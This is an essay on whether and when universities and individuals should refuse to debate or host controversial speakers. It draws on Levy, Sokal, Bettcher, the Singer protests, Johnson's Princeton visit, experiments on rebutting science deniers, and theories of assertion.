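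Sokal accuses the American Anthropological Association of doing this in 2023, when it and its Canadian counterpart cancelled a conference panel on why anthropologists still need the category of biological sex. In a statement headed "No Place For Transphobia in Anthropology", the association wrote that the panel contradicted "settled science" and would harm vulnerable members. Sokal concludes that the appeal to science was a pretext. Because the statement gives moral and scientific reasons together, it is hard to tell whether the scientific ones would have been enough. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the panel was good. Sokal is also a party to this dispute, since he argues in the same article that biological sex is binary.

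Fear can make a question look settled even when no state enforces an answer. Sokal cites an anonymous survey in which Clark and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American psychology professors about ten taboo claims. For each claim, some professors were certain it was true, some were certain it was false, and most were unsure. Those who leaned towards believing a claim tended to be more afraid of saying so. An outsider who judged the field by what professors said in public would therefore think it more united than it was. The survey doesn't show how often this happens with claims that aren't taboo, but taboo claims are the ones people are most likely to call settled.

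When disciplines disagree about a speaker, Sokal would let each decide for itself whom to invite, a rule that Simpson and Srinivasan hesitated over. A gender studies department need not invite Greer, but it may not stop the philosophers or biologists from inviting her. Philosophers who consider the gender theorist Judith Butler a charlatan may not stop the English department from hosting her. The rule is sensible because it lets a department keep its own standards without imposing them on others. But someone still has to decide which fields count as disciplines. Sokal thinks that theology doesn't produce knowledge and that universities should therefore have no theology departments. Theologians would disagree, and his rule can't settle that dispute.

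Sokal's most useful point is that people should distinguish poor method from unwelcome content. He quotes Humphrey Allen, who argues that universities should turn away bad arguments for true conclusions and welcome good arguments for false ones. A historian can check whether a speaker quotes documents accurately and deals with contrary evidence, whatever the speaker concludes. This is harder to do fairly when the conclusion is offensive. Sokal cites Savolainen (2024), who argues that readers are more likely to call a study flawed if its conclusions offend them. Before rejecting a speaker's method, the hosts could ask whether they would reject the same method if it supported their own side.

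However, a claim's content can sometimes be evidence of poor method. If a man claims to have proved that the Earth is flat, a physics department can safely assume that he has made a mistake, because competent people hardly ever reach that conclusion. Competent economists, by contrast, quite often conclude that a welfare programme does more harm than good. The inference also fails in a field that punishes dissent. Few competent Soviet biologists defended genetics in public by 1950, but people could learn very little about genetics from that.

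### What an invitation tells an audience

Suppose a university invites a man who denies that humans are warming the climate. Levy, in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, argues that the invitation is evidence for the man's view even before he speaks. The university could have invited many other people, and it normally chooses speakers who know their subject, so the invitation suggests that he is competent and that his view deserves a hearing. This is higher-order evidence, like Aisha's altitude, except that it gives people a reason to trust someone's reasoning rather than doubt it. If his view is false, the evidence is misleading.

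A climate scientist in the audience might then refute his arguments. Levy thinks this would not cancel the effect of the invitation, because the audience would still know that a university had considered the speaker worth hearing. Inviting a second speaker for balance wouldn't help either, since that would not show that inviting the first was a mistake.

The weight of an invitation as evidence depends on how the hosts choose speakers. Someone who climbs on a soapbox in Hyde Park gains no credibility from it, because nobody selected him. Levy's other example is *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary which claimed that root-canal treatment causes cancer. It gained a little credibility from being on Netflix, which selects its films, but would have gained none from being on YouTube, where anyone can post a video. In Bayesian terms, if a university is ten times as likely to invite a competent speaker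 as an incompetent one, an invitation has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of competence. If the audience learns that the speaker is the dean's cousin, or paid for a new library, the ratio may fall to about 1. Levy points out that this kind of personal information rebuts higher-order evidence, although people usually dismiss it as irrelevant to an argument.

Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, calls this a powerful consideration for refusing some speakers a platform. This consideration doesn't show that universities should always refuse them, and he accepts that suppressing speech has drawbacks.

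Levy probably overstates how little a rebuttal can do. A job reference matters a lot to an employer who has never met the applicant, but much less after they have worked together for a year. In the same way, people who hear a speaker fail to answer simple questions about his own subject have better evidence of his competence than the invitation gave them. Levy's argument applies better to people who can't follow the discussion, or who hear only that a famous university invited the speaker. That is why creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists, which they can advertise afterwards even if they lose.

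His argument also requires the hosts to know that the speaker is wrong, and Fantl thinks people often do know this even when they can't find the mistake. One reader objected that speakers in the most controversial cases dispute exactly this. Levy replied that people don't have to reopen a question whenever someone challenges the answer. De Pinedo and Villanueva, in *Epistemic De-Platforming*, similarly argue that nobody is automatically entitled to have their assertions treated as relevant alternatives to what we know. This is reasonable when someone denies evolution, but on a tipping issue the hosts need to show that they know the answer before they can use it to refuse someone a hearing.

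### What a refusal tells people

Levy admitted that a speaker who is denied a platform can use the refusal as evidence for his own side. In *Weighing the costs*, Peters and Nottelmann (2021) develop this into an argument against no-platforming. They set aside speakers who would break the law, talk impressive nonsense or manipulate their audience, and consider the more controversial cases.

When a university excludes its critics, outsiders learn that the beliefs of its staff face less criticism than they could, which gives them some reason to trust those beliefs less. They may also suspect that the staff had political reasons for the decision, and begin to doubt what the university tells them about vaccines or the climate. If the staff judged the speaker correctly, the refusal is misleading evidence too.

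The suspicion isn't always foolish. Peters and Nottelmann describe an experiment with 1,111 people in which those who were good at mathematics were 45% more likely to solve a problem correctly when the answer fitted their politics than when it went against them. Academics are presumably no better at ignoring their politics when they judge whether a speaker is competent.

Bayes' rule shows why two people can draw different conclusions from the same refusal. As an illustration, suppose that a fair university would cancel talks by 50% of incompetent speakers and 2% of competent ones, while a politically biased university would cancel talks by 50% of speakers with a certain view, whether or not they are competent. Two people each think their local university is equally likely to be fair or biased. One thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker with that view is competent, and the other thinks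 there is a 10% chance.

After the university cancels the talk, the person who respected the speaker should be about 68% sure that the speaker is competent, down from 80%, and think it 81% likely that the university is biased. The person who did not respect the speaker should go from 10% to about 5% on competence, and only from 50% to 53% on bias. The refusal therefore damages the university's reputation most among the speaker's sympathisers, the people the university most needs to persuade.

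A university that turns critics away also gives its students less practice in answering them. A lecturer can present the opposing case herself, but Peters and Nottelmann, like the Mills, doubt that this works as well. They cite an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in which 47 people discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. One member of each group, who was working with the experimenters, argued for a higher amount than the others wanted. She used the same script each time, but the experimenters told some groups that she was only playing devil's advocate. Participants who thought she meant it wrote down more thoughts on both sides of the question. Sokal cites Raul Hilberg, a leading historian of the Holocaust, who said that Robert Faurisson and other deniers had unintentionally helped historians by spurring them to do new research.

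The experiment was small, and a member of a discussion group is different from a visiting lecturer. Hilberg did not need Faurisson to visit his university, since he could read what Faurisson wrote. These examples support studying what real opponents say more than inviting them to speak.

Peters and Nottelmann conclude that universities face a dilemma, because each controversial case has good reasons on both sides and neither side clearly outweighs the other. But they show only that nobody has weighed the reasons properly, which doesn't mean that the reasons are equally strong. Levy said that the question of which risk is bigger is partly empirical, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue.

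Whether a question is settled doesn't determine whether to give someone a platform. Experts may have settled a question that much of the public still disputes, as with the human causes of climate change. If people already distrust universities, refusing to host a sceptic may deepen that distrust, and answering him may do more good. A university may also have reason to turn a speaker away when the question is open. It needs to hear from all sides, but some people may stay silent if they expect the discussion to be about whether they are who they say they are. In a British government survey published in 2018, 59% of the trans women and 56% of the trans men who responded said they had avoided expressing their gender identity because they feared a bad reaction. The survey did not cover whether a visiting speaker would keep them out of a debate, so it shows only that the worry is plausible.

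The hosts can also choose a suitable format. Peters and Nottelmann think a crank can take over a lecture more easily than a class with an expert there to reply. A graduation speech is worse still, because it honours the speaker and nobody can answer back. *Refusing debate*, a handbook chapter on no-platforming, similarly argues that a topic that should be open to debate in one forum need not be equally open in another.

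### Answering a science denier

Psychologists have tested what happens when people answer a science denier in public and when nobody does. The psychologist Philipp Schmid studies how deniers make weak arguments look strong. Schmid (2023) lists their usual techniques: citing fake experts, demanding the impossible, alleging conspiracies, reasoning badly and selecting convenient evidence. In 2019, he and a colleague published six online experiments with 1,773 people, five on vaccination and one on climate change.

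All the participants read or heard a denier's case. In one version, a Mr Miller argued that nobody should expect people to have a vaccine that was not 100% safe. The experimenters then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first got no reply to the denier. The second got a topic rebuttal, which gave facts such as the vaccine's good safety record. The third got a technique rebuttal, which explained what was wrong with the denier's reasoning. In reply to Mr Miller, a Mr Smith pointed out that no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin. The fourth group got both rebuttals. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

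In the first experiment, German students listened to a supposed radio show. The other five, which the researchers registered in advance, used written discussions and mostly more varied samples, including Americans. The researchers pooled the results. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

Averaged over all four conditions, the discussions lowered attitudes towards vaccination or climate action by 0.32 and intentions to act by 0.21. The denier lowered both most when nobody answered him. People who heard a reply ended up with attitudes 0.49 higher and intentions 0.57 higher than people who heard none. Topic rebuttal reduced the damage by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions, and technique rebuttal reduced it by 0.31 for both. Using both together was not clearly better than using one. In the climate experiment, the denier lowered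 attitudes but had no clear effect on intentions.

The researchers had worried that a rebuttal might strengthen the beliefs it was meant to weaken, but they found no evidence of this. The denier had more influence on American conservatives and on people who already had little confidence in vaccines. Rebuttals were often especially helpful for these groups.

These results give scientists a good reason to reply to a denier who is going to speak anyway. They don't show that anyone should invite him, because every participant heard the denier, and it might have been best if nobody had. They also don't test Levy's mechanism directly. That would require giving people the same speech and rebuttal while varying whether they thought a university had chosen the speaker or he had chosen himself. The participants answered straight after the discussion, so the experiments don't show how long a rebuttal's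 effect lasts. The journalist Jesse Singal quotes the researchers' caution that facing deniers in public debates is "only one building block" in fighting misinformation. Another is teaching people to recognise misinformation before they meet it.

### From vaccines to moral questions

Some of this applies to moral questions with little change. An invitation from a prestigious university suggests that a speaker deserves a hearing, whether he is talking about vaccines or slavery, and a refusal may look political in either case. Critics can use topic rebuttals against the factual claims in moral arguments. Technique rebuttals may work too, since people also cite fake experts and choose convenient evidence in moral arguments.

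But the experimenters could count it as a success when people came to view vaccination more favourably, because there was already good evidence that vaccines are safe. If an experiment made people view abortion more favourably, opponents of abortion would count it as a failure. Experiments can measure whether a reply changes an audience's views, but not whether the change brings them closer to the right moral answer.

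Expert agreement is also harder to use on moral questions because, as McGrath points out, nobody can check moral opinions as they can check weather forecasts. If scholars must accept a moral claim to be considered competent in their discipline, their agreement provides hardly any evidence for the claim, because anyone who disagreed would have been excluded. This is the best reason for Sokal's unease about moral axioms. Gender studies scholars may still be right about homosexuality, as Sokal believes they are, but other people need to hear their reasons.

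A moral question can still count as closed under Hand's criterion. The case for slavery depended on false claims about the people it enslaved and on principles that its defenders would not have accepted if they had been the slaves. A university that declines to host a defender of slavery can give these reasons to anyone who asks. Turning away one side of the abortion debate would be much harder to explain, since careful philosophers still defend both sides and neither has shown that the other is unreasonable.

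## Refusing debate because of what debating does or shows

Some people refuse to debate because a debate would harm the people it is about, and others because they think a decent person wouldn't stop to weigh the matter. Either reason could hold even if the opposing argument were a good one.

### "My existence is not up for debate"

In 2018, the British philosopher Kathleen Stock published a series of posts questioning whether trans women are women. She wrote as a gender-critical feminist, one who defines women by sex rather than gender identity, and treated this question as separate from how people should treat trans women. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, asked the trans philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher to reply.

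Bettcher (2018), in *When Tables Speak*, objected to treating the question of whether trans women are women like any other puzzle in metaphysics, such as whether tables exist. Unlike tables, trans people hear what philosophers say about them, and many have faced abuse from people who denied their gender. Bettcher herself had suffered a public assault meant to prove she was a man. Inviting her to prove her womanhood at a philosophical forum is therefore very different from inviting her to discuss whether numbers exist.

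She also accused Stock of contradicting herself. By Bettcher's account, Stock accepted that people should treat trans women as women in most settings. But asking a woman to prove that she is a woman doesn't treat her as one, so trans women didn't get that treatment in the discussion itself. The charge of inconsistency applies only to opponents who have made the same concession, although the question may hurt just as much coming from someone who hasn't.

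Bettcher was willing to debate. She answered several of Stock's points, for example by describing the harassment she would risk in a men's toilet, and said she would welcome a conversation with gender-critical feminists who knew the subject. She complained that Stock had ignored about fifty years of writing on the subject. She added that trans philosophers who do refuse may be exhausted, or unwilling to draw attention to poor work, and that their opponents then conclude that these philosophers have no arguments.

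"Existence" can mean several things here. In Bettcher's case, the dispute is about whether she belongs to the category she says she belongs to, not whether she exists. Other disputes are about whether people like the speaker should have been born, or which race a swimmer may enter. Someone who says that a debate about swimming is a debate about their existence has to explain the connection.

Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, describes another burden of debating, which can arise even when everyone is polite. Epistemic exploitation, as she defines it, occurs when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. The work is unpaid and often distressing, and it takes time from other things. Berenstain counts it as exploitation even if the listener learns something, because the listener benefits from work that burdens the speaker.

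The compulsion usually comes from how people will judge a refusal. In Berenstain's example, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, and Amina tells her not to. Amina's white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't want to explain the history behind her reaction. But if she says so, Ben may see her as the stereotypical angry Black woman.

If she explains, Ben may doubt her, which creates more work. Berenstain points out that speakers should answer real objections, but that people who have misunderstood something should correct their own mistake. When someone uninformed presents a misunderstanding as an objection, onlookers may not notice the difference, and so will think Amina has lost if she stops replying.

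This is a good reason not to read much into silence. It is harder to use as a rule for debates, because the parties often disagree about which remarks are misunderstandings. Berenstain thinks that people who experience a form of oppression are better placed to judge, because they can also learn about it from their own lives, while everyone else has only other people's reports. Ben should therefore trust Amina about what such encounters are like and how often they happen. He has less reason to defer to her about what the law should be, because that also depends on how the law would affect other people. Berenstain also accepts that some people freely choose to explain. Her argument entitles Amina to decline, but not to stop Ben from asking someone who is willing.

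### Whether the policy question is open

In *The gender wars, academic freedom and education* (2021), Suissa, a philosopher, and Sullivan, a sociologist, object to campaigners who try to end the discussion for everyone. Both say they fully support trans people's existing legal protection from discrimination, but they consider other questions open. At the time, Britain was considering whether to let people change their legal sex by declaration, and people disagreed about when sex should matter in sport, prisons and official statistics. Suissa and Sullivan argue that if "trans women are women" is literally true in every context, there is nothing left to discuss about when having a male body matters. Campaigners who demand agreement with the slogan and add "no debate" therefore answer all the policy questions at once. Suissa and Sullivan draw a comparison with religion, where people can respect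 a believer's right to practise a faith without sharing it.

Suissa and Sullivan also describe what has happened to people who disagreed. The University of Essex cancelled a criminologist's talk on trans rights in prisons after protests, and Oxford had to provide security at a historian's lectures because of threats. Suissa and Sullivan themselves have reported violent threats to the police. They point out that university administrators treat an event as high risk if its opponents have threatened it, which rewards the people who make threats.

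Neither Bettcher's nor Berenstain's argument supports threats, and a trans philosopher who declines an invitation does not silence anyone. But Suissa and Sullivan are right that a policy on prisons also affects other prisoners, who have a claim to be heard too.

Bliss and Gatley (2025), in *Academic freedom, education, and 'the gender wars'*, reply that academic freedom, like free speech, ends where it harms others. They think that trans people in Britain already face a hostile environment, and that lecturers who publicly question trans lives could make it harder for young trans students at their university to flourish and could lend academic approval to hostile press coverage. They conclude only that academics should hold these debates with care, not that they must avoid them.

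They compare this restraint with research ethics panels, which can stop an experiment that would harm its participants. But a panel protects participants from what researchers do to them, and doesn't consider how newspapers will interpret the results. A panel that did would have to guess at the harm, and anyone who disliked a conclusion would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The case for taking care is stronger without the comparison, since a seminar can usually discuss a policy without demanding that one of its members justify herself.

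Officials can address much of the dispute about prisons, for example, without requiring anyone to prove that they are a woman. They can ask how likely a trans woman is to be attacked in a men's prison, and how likely she is to harm anyone in a women's prison. This resembles Thomson's approach to abortion, which leaves the most divisive question aside. It won't work everywhere, because statisticians designing a census have to say what they mean by "sex", and some people will find any answer insulting.

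### The protests against Singer

Disabled people have objected to a debate that is more literally about their existence. Peter Singer thinks a newborn is not yet a person, because it isn't aware of itself as existing over time and has no preferences about its future. He argues that the law should allow parents to have some severely disabled newborns killed, and that they may then have another child with a better chance of happiness.

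In 1989, according to History Today's *Return to the Planet of the Apes?*, protesters repeatedly disrupted a German university course based on Peter Singer's book *Practical Ethics*, and the professor had to cancel it. Singer was due to speak at a private symposium in Marburg and give a public lecture in Dortmund. The Marburg organisers withdrew their invitation because of the public lecture. The Dortmund hosts then cancelled the lecture after protests and hostile articles in *Der Spiegel*.

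In 1940 and 1941, the Nazi state murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, and doctors selected the victims. *Silencing the singer* (1991), an article in the Hastings Center Report, connects the German protests against Singer with this history. A German who saw a university invite a philosopher to discuss which babies parents should be allowed to have killed had reason to fear what the discussion might lead to. Refuting Singer in the lecture hall would not have met the protesters' objection, since they thought nobody should be holding the discussion.

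*A German Attack on Applied Ethics* (Singer, 1992) describes an attack on the whole field by a coalition of left-wing organisations, disability groups and conservative believers in the sanctity of life, which had forced the cancellation of conferences and disrupted classes. In an earlier essay, *On Being Silenced in Germany* (1991), Singer, three of whose grandparents had died in the Holocaust, recalled a lecture in Zurich at which protesters chanted "Singer raus" ("Singer out") and one protester pulled off his glasses and broke them. In a letter published in The New Criterion's *Peter Singer*, a defender explained that Singer claimed he should be able to speak without disruption once invited, and that hosts should not withdraw an invitation because of threats, but did not claim a right to be invited.

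The protests may also have spread his views. Singer reported that the German edition of *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in the year after June 1989 than in the previous five years, and that German philosophers were discussing euthanasia more than before. He had an interest in saying so, but sales figures are easy to check. If the protesters wanted to keep his ideas from readers, they seem to have failed, though they did make Germans aware that disabled people found the discussion intolerable.

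Some Germans formed their opinion of Singer from the protests. In Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *On the Debate Surrounding Peter Singer*, the author admits to having distrusted Singer because of the controversy, but decided after reading his books that much of it had come from misunderstandings and malicious insinuations. The German humanist foundation was giving Singer an award, so this account is hardly neutral, but it fits Suissa and Sullivan's warning that people who refuse to engage with a view often misrepresent it. The refusals continued, and Why Evolution Is True's *Peter Singer disinvited from philosophy meeting in Germany for views on euthanasia* (2015) reported another withdrawn invitation a quarter of a century later.

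### Johnson's decision to debate him

Harriet McBryde Johnson was a disability rights lawyer in South Carolina who was born with a muscle-wasting disease. In 2001, Not Dead Yet, a group that opposes assisted suicide and the killing of disabled people, sent her to protest at a lecture by Singer in Charleston. She argued with him from the floor for ten minutes, and they continued by email until he invited her to speak at Princeton.

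In *Unspeakable Conversations*, Johnson (2003) explains that she agreed with Not Dead Yet's reasons for refusing to debate Singer: a forum would make his views look legitimate, disabled people's lives should not be a subject for debate, and any opponent he picked would be a token. She accepted his invitation anyway because, if she declined, he could say that he had offered disabled people a platform and they had refused rational discussion. She didn't expect to change his mind, but she thought she might reach a student or two, and she knew it would make a good story.

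Singer had proposed an exchange with his undergraduates and another open to the whole university. To Johnson, that sounded like debating her life on her opponent's ground with him as moderator. She offered instead to open his class with her own talk and then take questions, and to discuss assisted suicide that evening in a more neutral forum. She also insisted that they call each other "Ms. Johnson" and "Mr. Singer" in class, because first names would look too friendly.

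Johnson's argument with Singer made some progress, mostly before she got to Princeton. Singer had told her that his proposal rested partly on adoptive parents' preference for healthy babies. She asked whether a law that let people kill mixed-race babies, who she believed were about as hard to place, wouldn't endorse racial prejudice. Singer agreed that this would be horrible, but said that disability, unlike race, makes a person "worse off". Johnson denied it. She argued that people born with a disability build their lives around it, and said that she had enjoyed the beach as a child without being able to run on it. They had found a premise that much of his case depended on, and she knew things about it that he didn't.

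But this was hard on her. When people asked if it was hard to discuss publicly whether her life should have happened, she said it was both "very difficult" and "horribly easy". At dinner, a philosophy professor asked her to set aside the inequality that disabled people face so that he could find the real basis of her opposition to assisted suicide. She asked why anyone would want to do that, since the inequality was much of her point.

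Johnson's friends worried that her good manners had worked in Singer's favour. One was appalled that she had let him help her move her arm at dinner, which made him look kind. Johnson had come to think that he was kind, in his way. Her sister reminded her that some Nazis had been very pleasant, and Johnson wondered whether Singer had just flattered her. She decided that she couldn't call him a monster without saying the same of everyone who thinks that disabled people are worse off, including most of her non-disabled friends.

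Nobody measured what the 150 students believed before and after her visit, so we can't say whether she or Not Dead Yet was right about its effect. But she was right that Singer already had a chair at Princeton and that his students would discuss infanticide whether she came or not, which protesters sometimes overlook. Her refusal would have removed a disabled person from the discussion without stopping it. Bettcher quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Amy Marvin, who wished she could stay silent but had "no choice in having my existence debated". An appeal to injury is more persuasive when refusing would prevent the injury. When it wouldn't, each person still has to decide whether they can bear to take part, and nobody else can fairly demand that they do.

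Johnson's friends also had some reason to fear that her name would become linked with Singer's. When she died in 2008, the New York Times Magazine asked Singer to write its tribute to her. Media Dis-n-Dat's *Peter Singer writes Harriet McBryde Johnson remembrance in NY Times* (2008) reported that many people in the disability rights community were upset.

### What taking time to think reveals

Johnson was angrier with the audience in Charleston than with Singer. Two hundred of her neighbours had listened to him with polite interest, when she thought decent people would have run him out of town. She objected partly because people who need to hear the case for killing disabled babies before rejecting it seem less firmly opposed than she would like her neighbours to be.

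Psychologists have tested whether people generally judge others this way. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel, Elson and colleagues studied taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a thing people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against an ordinary good such as money. Participants judged Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In another, called a tragic trade-off, he had only one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it.

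The experimenters also varied what Robert chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and thought about it for a long time. When the choice was between Johnny and the money, participants judged Robert most favourably if he saved the boy at once, and less favourably if he saved him after long thought. When the choice was between two boys, participants judged him more favourably if he thought for a long time.

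Participants seem to have treated the time Robert took as a sign of how much each option attracted him, rather than simply disliking hesitation. If he needed all afternoon to choose Johnny, the money must have seriously tempted him. Anscombe drew a similar conclusion about someone who considers it an open question whether to execute the innocent.

The inference can be wrong. If a million dollars' worth of equipment could save several other children, Robert's choice was tragic, though it looked like a choice between a child and money. An administrator who saw this would have good reason to think longer, and might be blamed for it. People who condemn all such reflection make it harder for hospitals to notice whom their spending leaves out.

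### The envelope game

In *Cooperate without Looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) used game theory to explain why people might care whether a partner considers what he would lose by being loyal, as well as whether he is loyal. Their model has two players who may meet for many rounds.

At the start of each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing his reward for defecting (letting player 2 down). The reward is small with probability *p* and large with probability 1 − *p*. He chooses whether to look inside, then whether to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees both choices. She then either stays or ends the relationship, in which case neither player gets anything more. If she stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

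Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to each of them per round. The reward for defecting is 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. If he defects, she loses 6. The chance of another round is 0.8, so a relationship that neither ends lasts 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average and is worth 5 to each player.

If player 2 leaves only when player 1 defects, he does best to check every time what he would get by defecting. He cooperates when it is 2, because the relationship is worth more, and defects when it is 12. This policy is worth about 8.9 to him, but player 2 can expect to lose about 1.1 overall, so she would be better off not playing, even if he cooperates in four rounds out of five.

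Now suppose she leaves whenever he looks, even if he goes on to cooperate. Once he has looked, he has nothing to gain by cooperating, so he will take whatever he finds, which averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. If he never looks and always cooperates, he gets 5, so he leaves the envelope sealed, and she gets 5 as well. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

In general, write *a* for player 1's payoff from cooperating in one round, and *c*ₛ and *c*ₗ for the small and large rewards, both of which are bigger than *a*. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if:

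*a* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × *c*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₗ

The left side is the value of the whole relationship, and the right side is the average reward for defecting. Player 2 must also be willing to carry out her threat to leave. If she expects a partner who has looked once to keep looking and to defect whenever the reward is large, staying gives her an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 per round, so she does better by leaving.

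Whether looking matters depends on the size of the large reward. If it were 20, the average reward would be 5.6, more than the 5 the relationship is worth, so player 1 would do better to defect without opening the envelope. If it were only 4, he would cooperate even after seeing it, so player 2 would have no need to care whether he looked. She should care when a large temptation is rare but big enough that he would defect if he saw it, and his defecting would hurt her badly.

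This makes sense of some refusals to debate. Suppose a trans woman's colleagues hold a discussion about whether she is really a woman, and a friend of hers refuses to attend. By staying away, the friend shows that her support doesn't depend on how the discussion goes. A friend who attended, weighed both sides and sided with her would have reassured her less, because a more persuasive speaker might later change that friend's mind.

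But an argument, unlike the envelope in the model, may contain information that player 2 would want player 1 to have. The envelope contains only a bribe, and player 2 always wants player 1 to cooperate. If a man has promised to help his sister through a course of treatment, and someone offers him evidence that it is harming her, he doesn't show his loyalty by refusing to look at the evidence.

### Cooperating without calculating

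The model predicts that people will calculate less when somebody is watching. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments with real money. Participants first decided whether to pay to help someone. They then played a trust game in which an observer chose how much money to send them and they chose how much of the proceeds to return.

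In one experiment, participants could find out exactly what helping would cost before they decided, or help without finding out. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. Some participants knew that an observer would learn how they had reached their decision, and others that the observer would learn only the decision itself.

In both experiments, participants were more likely to help without calculating when the observer would know whether they had calculated. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who had calculated, and the uncalculating helpers did return more money. Helping without calculating was therefore partly for show, but it was still an accurate sign of trustworthiness. Likewise, a person who refuses to debate while friends are watching may be trying to impress them and may also be more dependable than one who weighs the arguments.

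These were small decisions between strangers, and refusing to look up a price is very different from refusing to hear a moral argument. Observers could also check whether their trust was justified by counting the money that came back. Someone who admires a friend for refusing to debate can later find out whether the friend stayed loyal to the cause, but that doesn't show whether the cause deserved it.

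The main limit of this ground for refusing is that people can commit themselves just as firmly to something false. A planter in the 1850s who would not hear emancipation discussed at his table showed other slaveholders that they could rely on him. If people with a bad cause refuse to debate as often as people with a good one, a refusal gives an outsider no evidence about which kind of cause it is.

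Tetlock and his colleagues found similar reactions in groups with very different commitments. Racial egalitarians were the most reluctant to use risk statistics that were correlated with race, and the angriest with people who used them. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject speculation about Bible stories, such as what would have become of Jesus if Joseph had left Mary. Each group was protecting something it held sacred, and an observer could not tell from the strength of either reaction whether the belief behind it was true.

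Johnson also refused one debate at Princeton. A student asked how she justified eating meat, and she answered that she hadn't studied the subject. When Singer later began to explain his view of animals, she stopped him, saying she had lived in "blissful ignorance" and wasn't prepared to give it up that day. Singer could conclude from her refusal that his arguments were unlikely to change what she ate, but he couldn't conclude that she was right to eat meat.

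## What an assertion without reasons gives its hearer

When Johnson stopped Singer from explaining his view of animals, she made no claim about whether it is wrong to eat them. Suppose instead that Nora, a dinner guest, says, "Eating meat is wrong, and I don't want to discuss it." Tom, sitting next to her, has heard a claim without reasons and has to decide what to make of it.

Nora has asserted, by Austin's distinction, that eating meat is wrong whether or not she convinces Tom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has not told Lisa, let alone convinced her, but he has still made the assertion. A speaker who only wants to put a claim on record therefore needs much less from an audience than one who wants to persuade it.

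### What a speaker owes after asserting something

Philosophers disagree about what kind of act an assertion is, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers. One comes from Robert Stalnaker, who in 1978 described assertion by its effect on the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty and Barney take it for granted that today will be dry, but not that it will be warm enough to swim. Betty reads the forecast and tells Barney it will be warm enough. They can then ignore every possibility in which it is too cold, and plan their afternoon.

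On this account, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, and hearers can reject it. Tom can still do so when Nora refuses to discuss meat. If he says he disagrees, the guests can't go on as though everyone accepted her claim. People who say that a question is not up for debate often want others to treat the answer as already part of the common ground, rather than as a proposal. Speakers can also treat a claim this way without saying so. Someone who says either "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" or "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew" takes for granted that she drank it. In the same way, someone who says "Britain took too long to see that slavery was wrong" takes for granted that slavery was wrong, and anyone who wants to dispute that has to change the subject.

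Stalnaker's account leaves out the speaker's responsibility. Someone who says "Let's suppose that it will be warm" also narrows the possibilities for a while, but nobody can complain if the day turns out cold. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes as influential the view that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. Brandom's account and other versions of this view put the speaker's responsibility first. If Tom appropriately asks Nora why eating meat is wrong and she refuses to answer, she hasn't withdrawn her claim and still owes a defence of it. Until she gives one, others have less right to rely on her word. If Tom repeats the claim at home and his sister challenges it, he can only refer her to Nora, who won't give her a reason either.

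Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that people should assert only what they know. The rule explains why "Eating meat is wrong, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, and why people answer assertions by asking "How do you know?" It also explains why people shouldn't flatly tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost when they know only that the odds were against it. Other philosophers prefer a weaker rule, requiring only truth or good grounds, or a stronger one requiring certainty. Simion (2018), in *The Explanation Proffering Norm of Moral Assertion*, sets out a common argument for Williamson's rule. People learn most of what they know from others, and speakers can rarely pass on knowledge they don't have. She compares the rule to a speed limit, which makes sense even though driving faster may occasionally prevent an accident.

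Under Williamson's rule, Nora may refuse to give reasons as long as she knows that eating meat is wrong, even if she can't show it. But if her claim is false, she has broken the rule however sincere she is, and Tom can't tell from her refusal whether she has. A slaveholder who sincerely said that slavery was acceptable broke the rule without realizing it.

### The value of a bare assertion as evidence

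Tom can use Nora's remark as evidence without deciding what she owes him. Suppose he gives her claim a probability of 0.3 before she speaks, and thinks she would be four times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. His odds then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 0.63. If he thinks she would be equally likely to make the claim in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should stay at 0.3. Hearing her repeat it gives him no further evidence, since she would repeat it whether or not it were true.

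For the ratio to be as high as four, Nora must either know something Tom doesn't, perhaps from working in a slaughterhouse, or be good at judging what they both know. If she gave her reasons, Tom would depend less on his estimate of the ratio. If she said that pigs suffer on most farms, he could look it up, even if he thought she would say anything to win an argument. If he distrusted her that much, an assertion without reasons would be useless to him.

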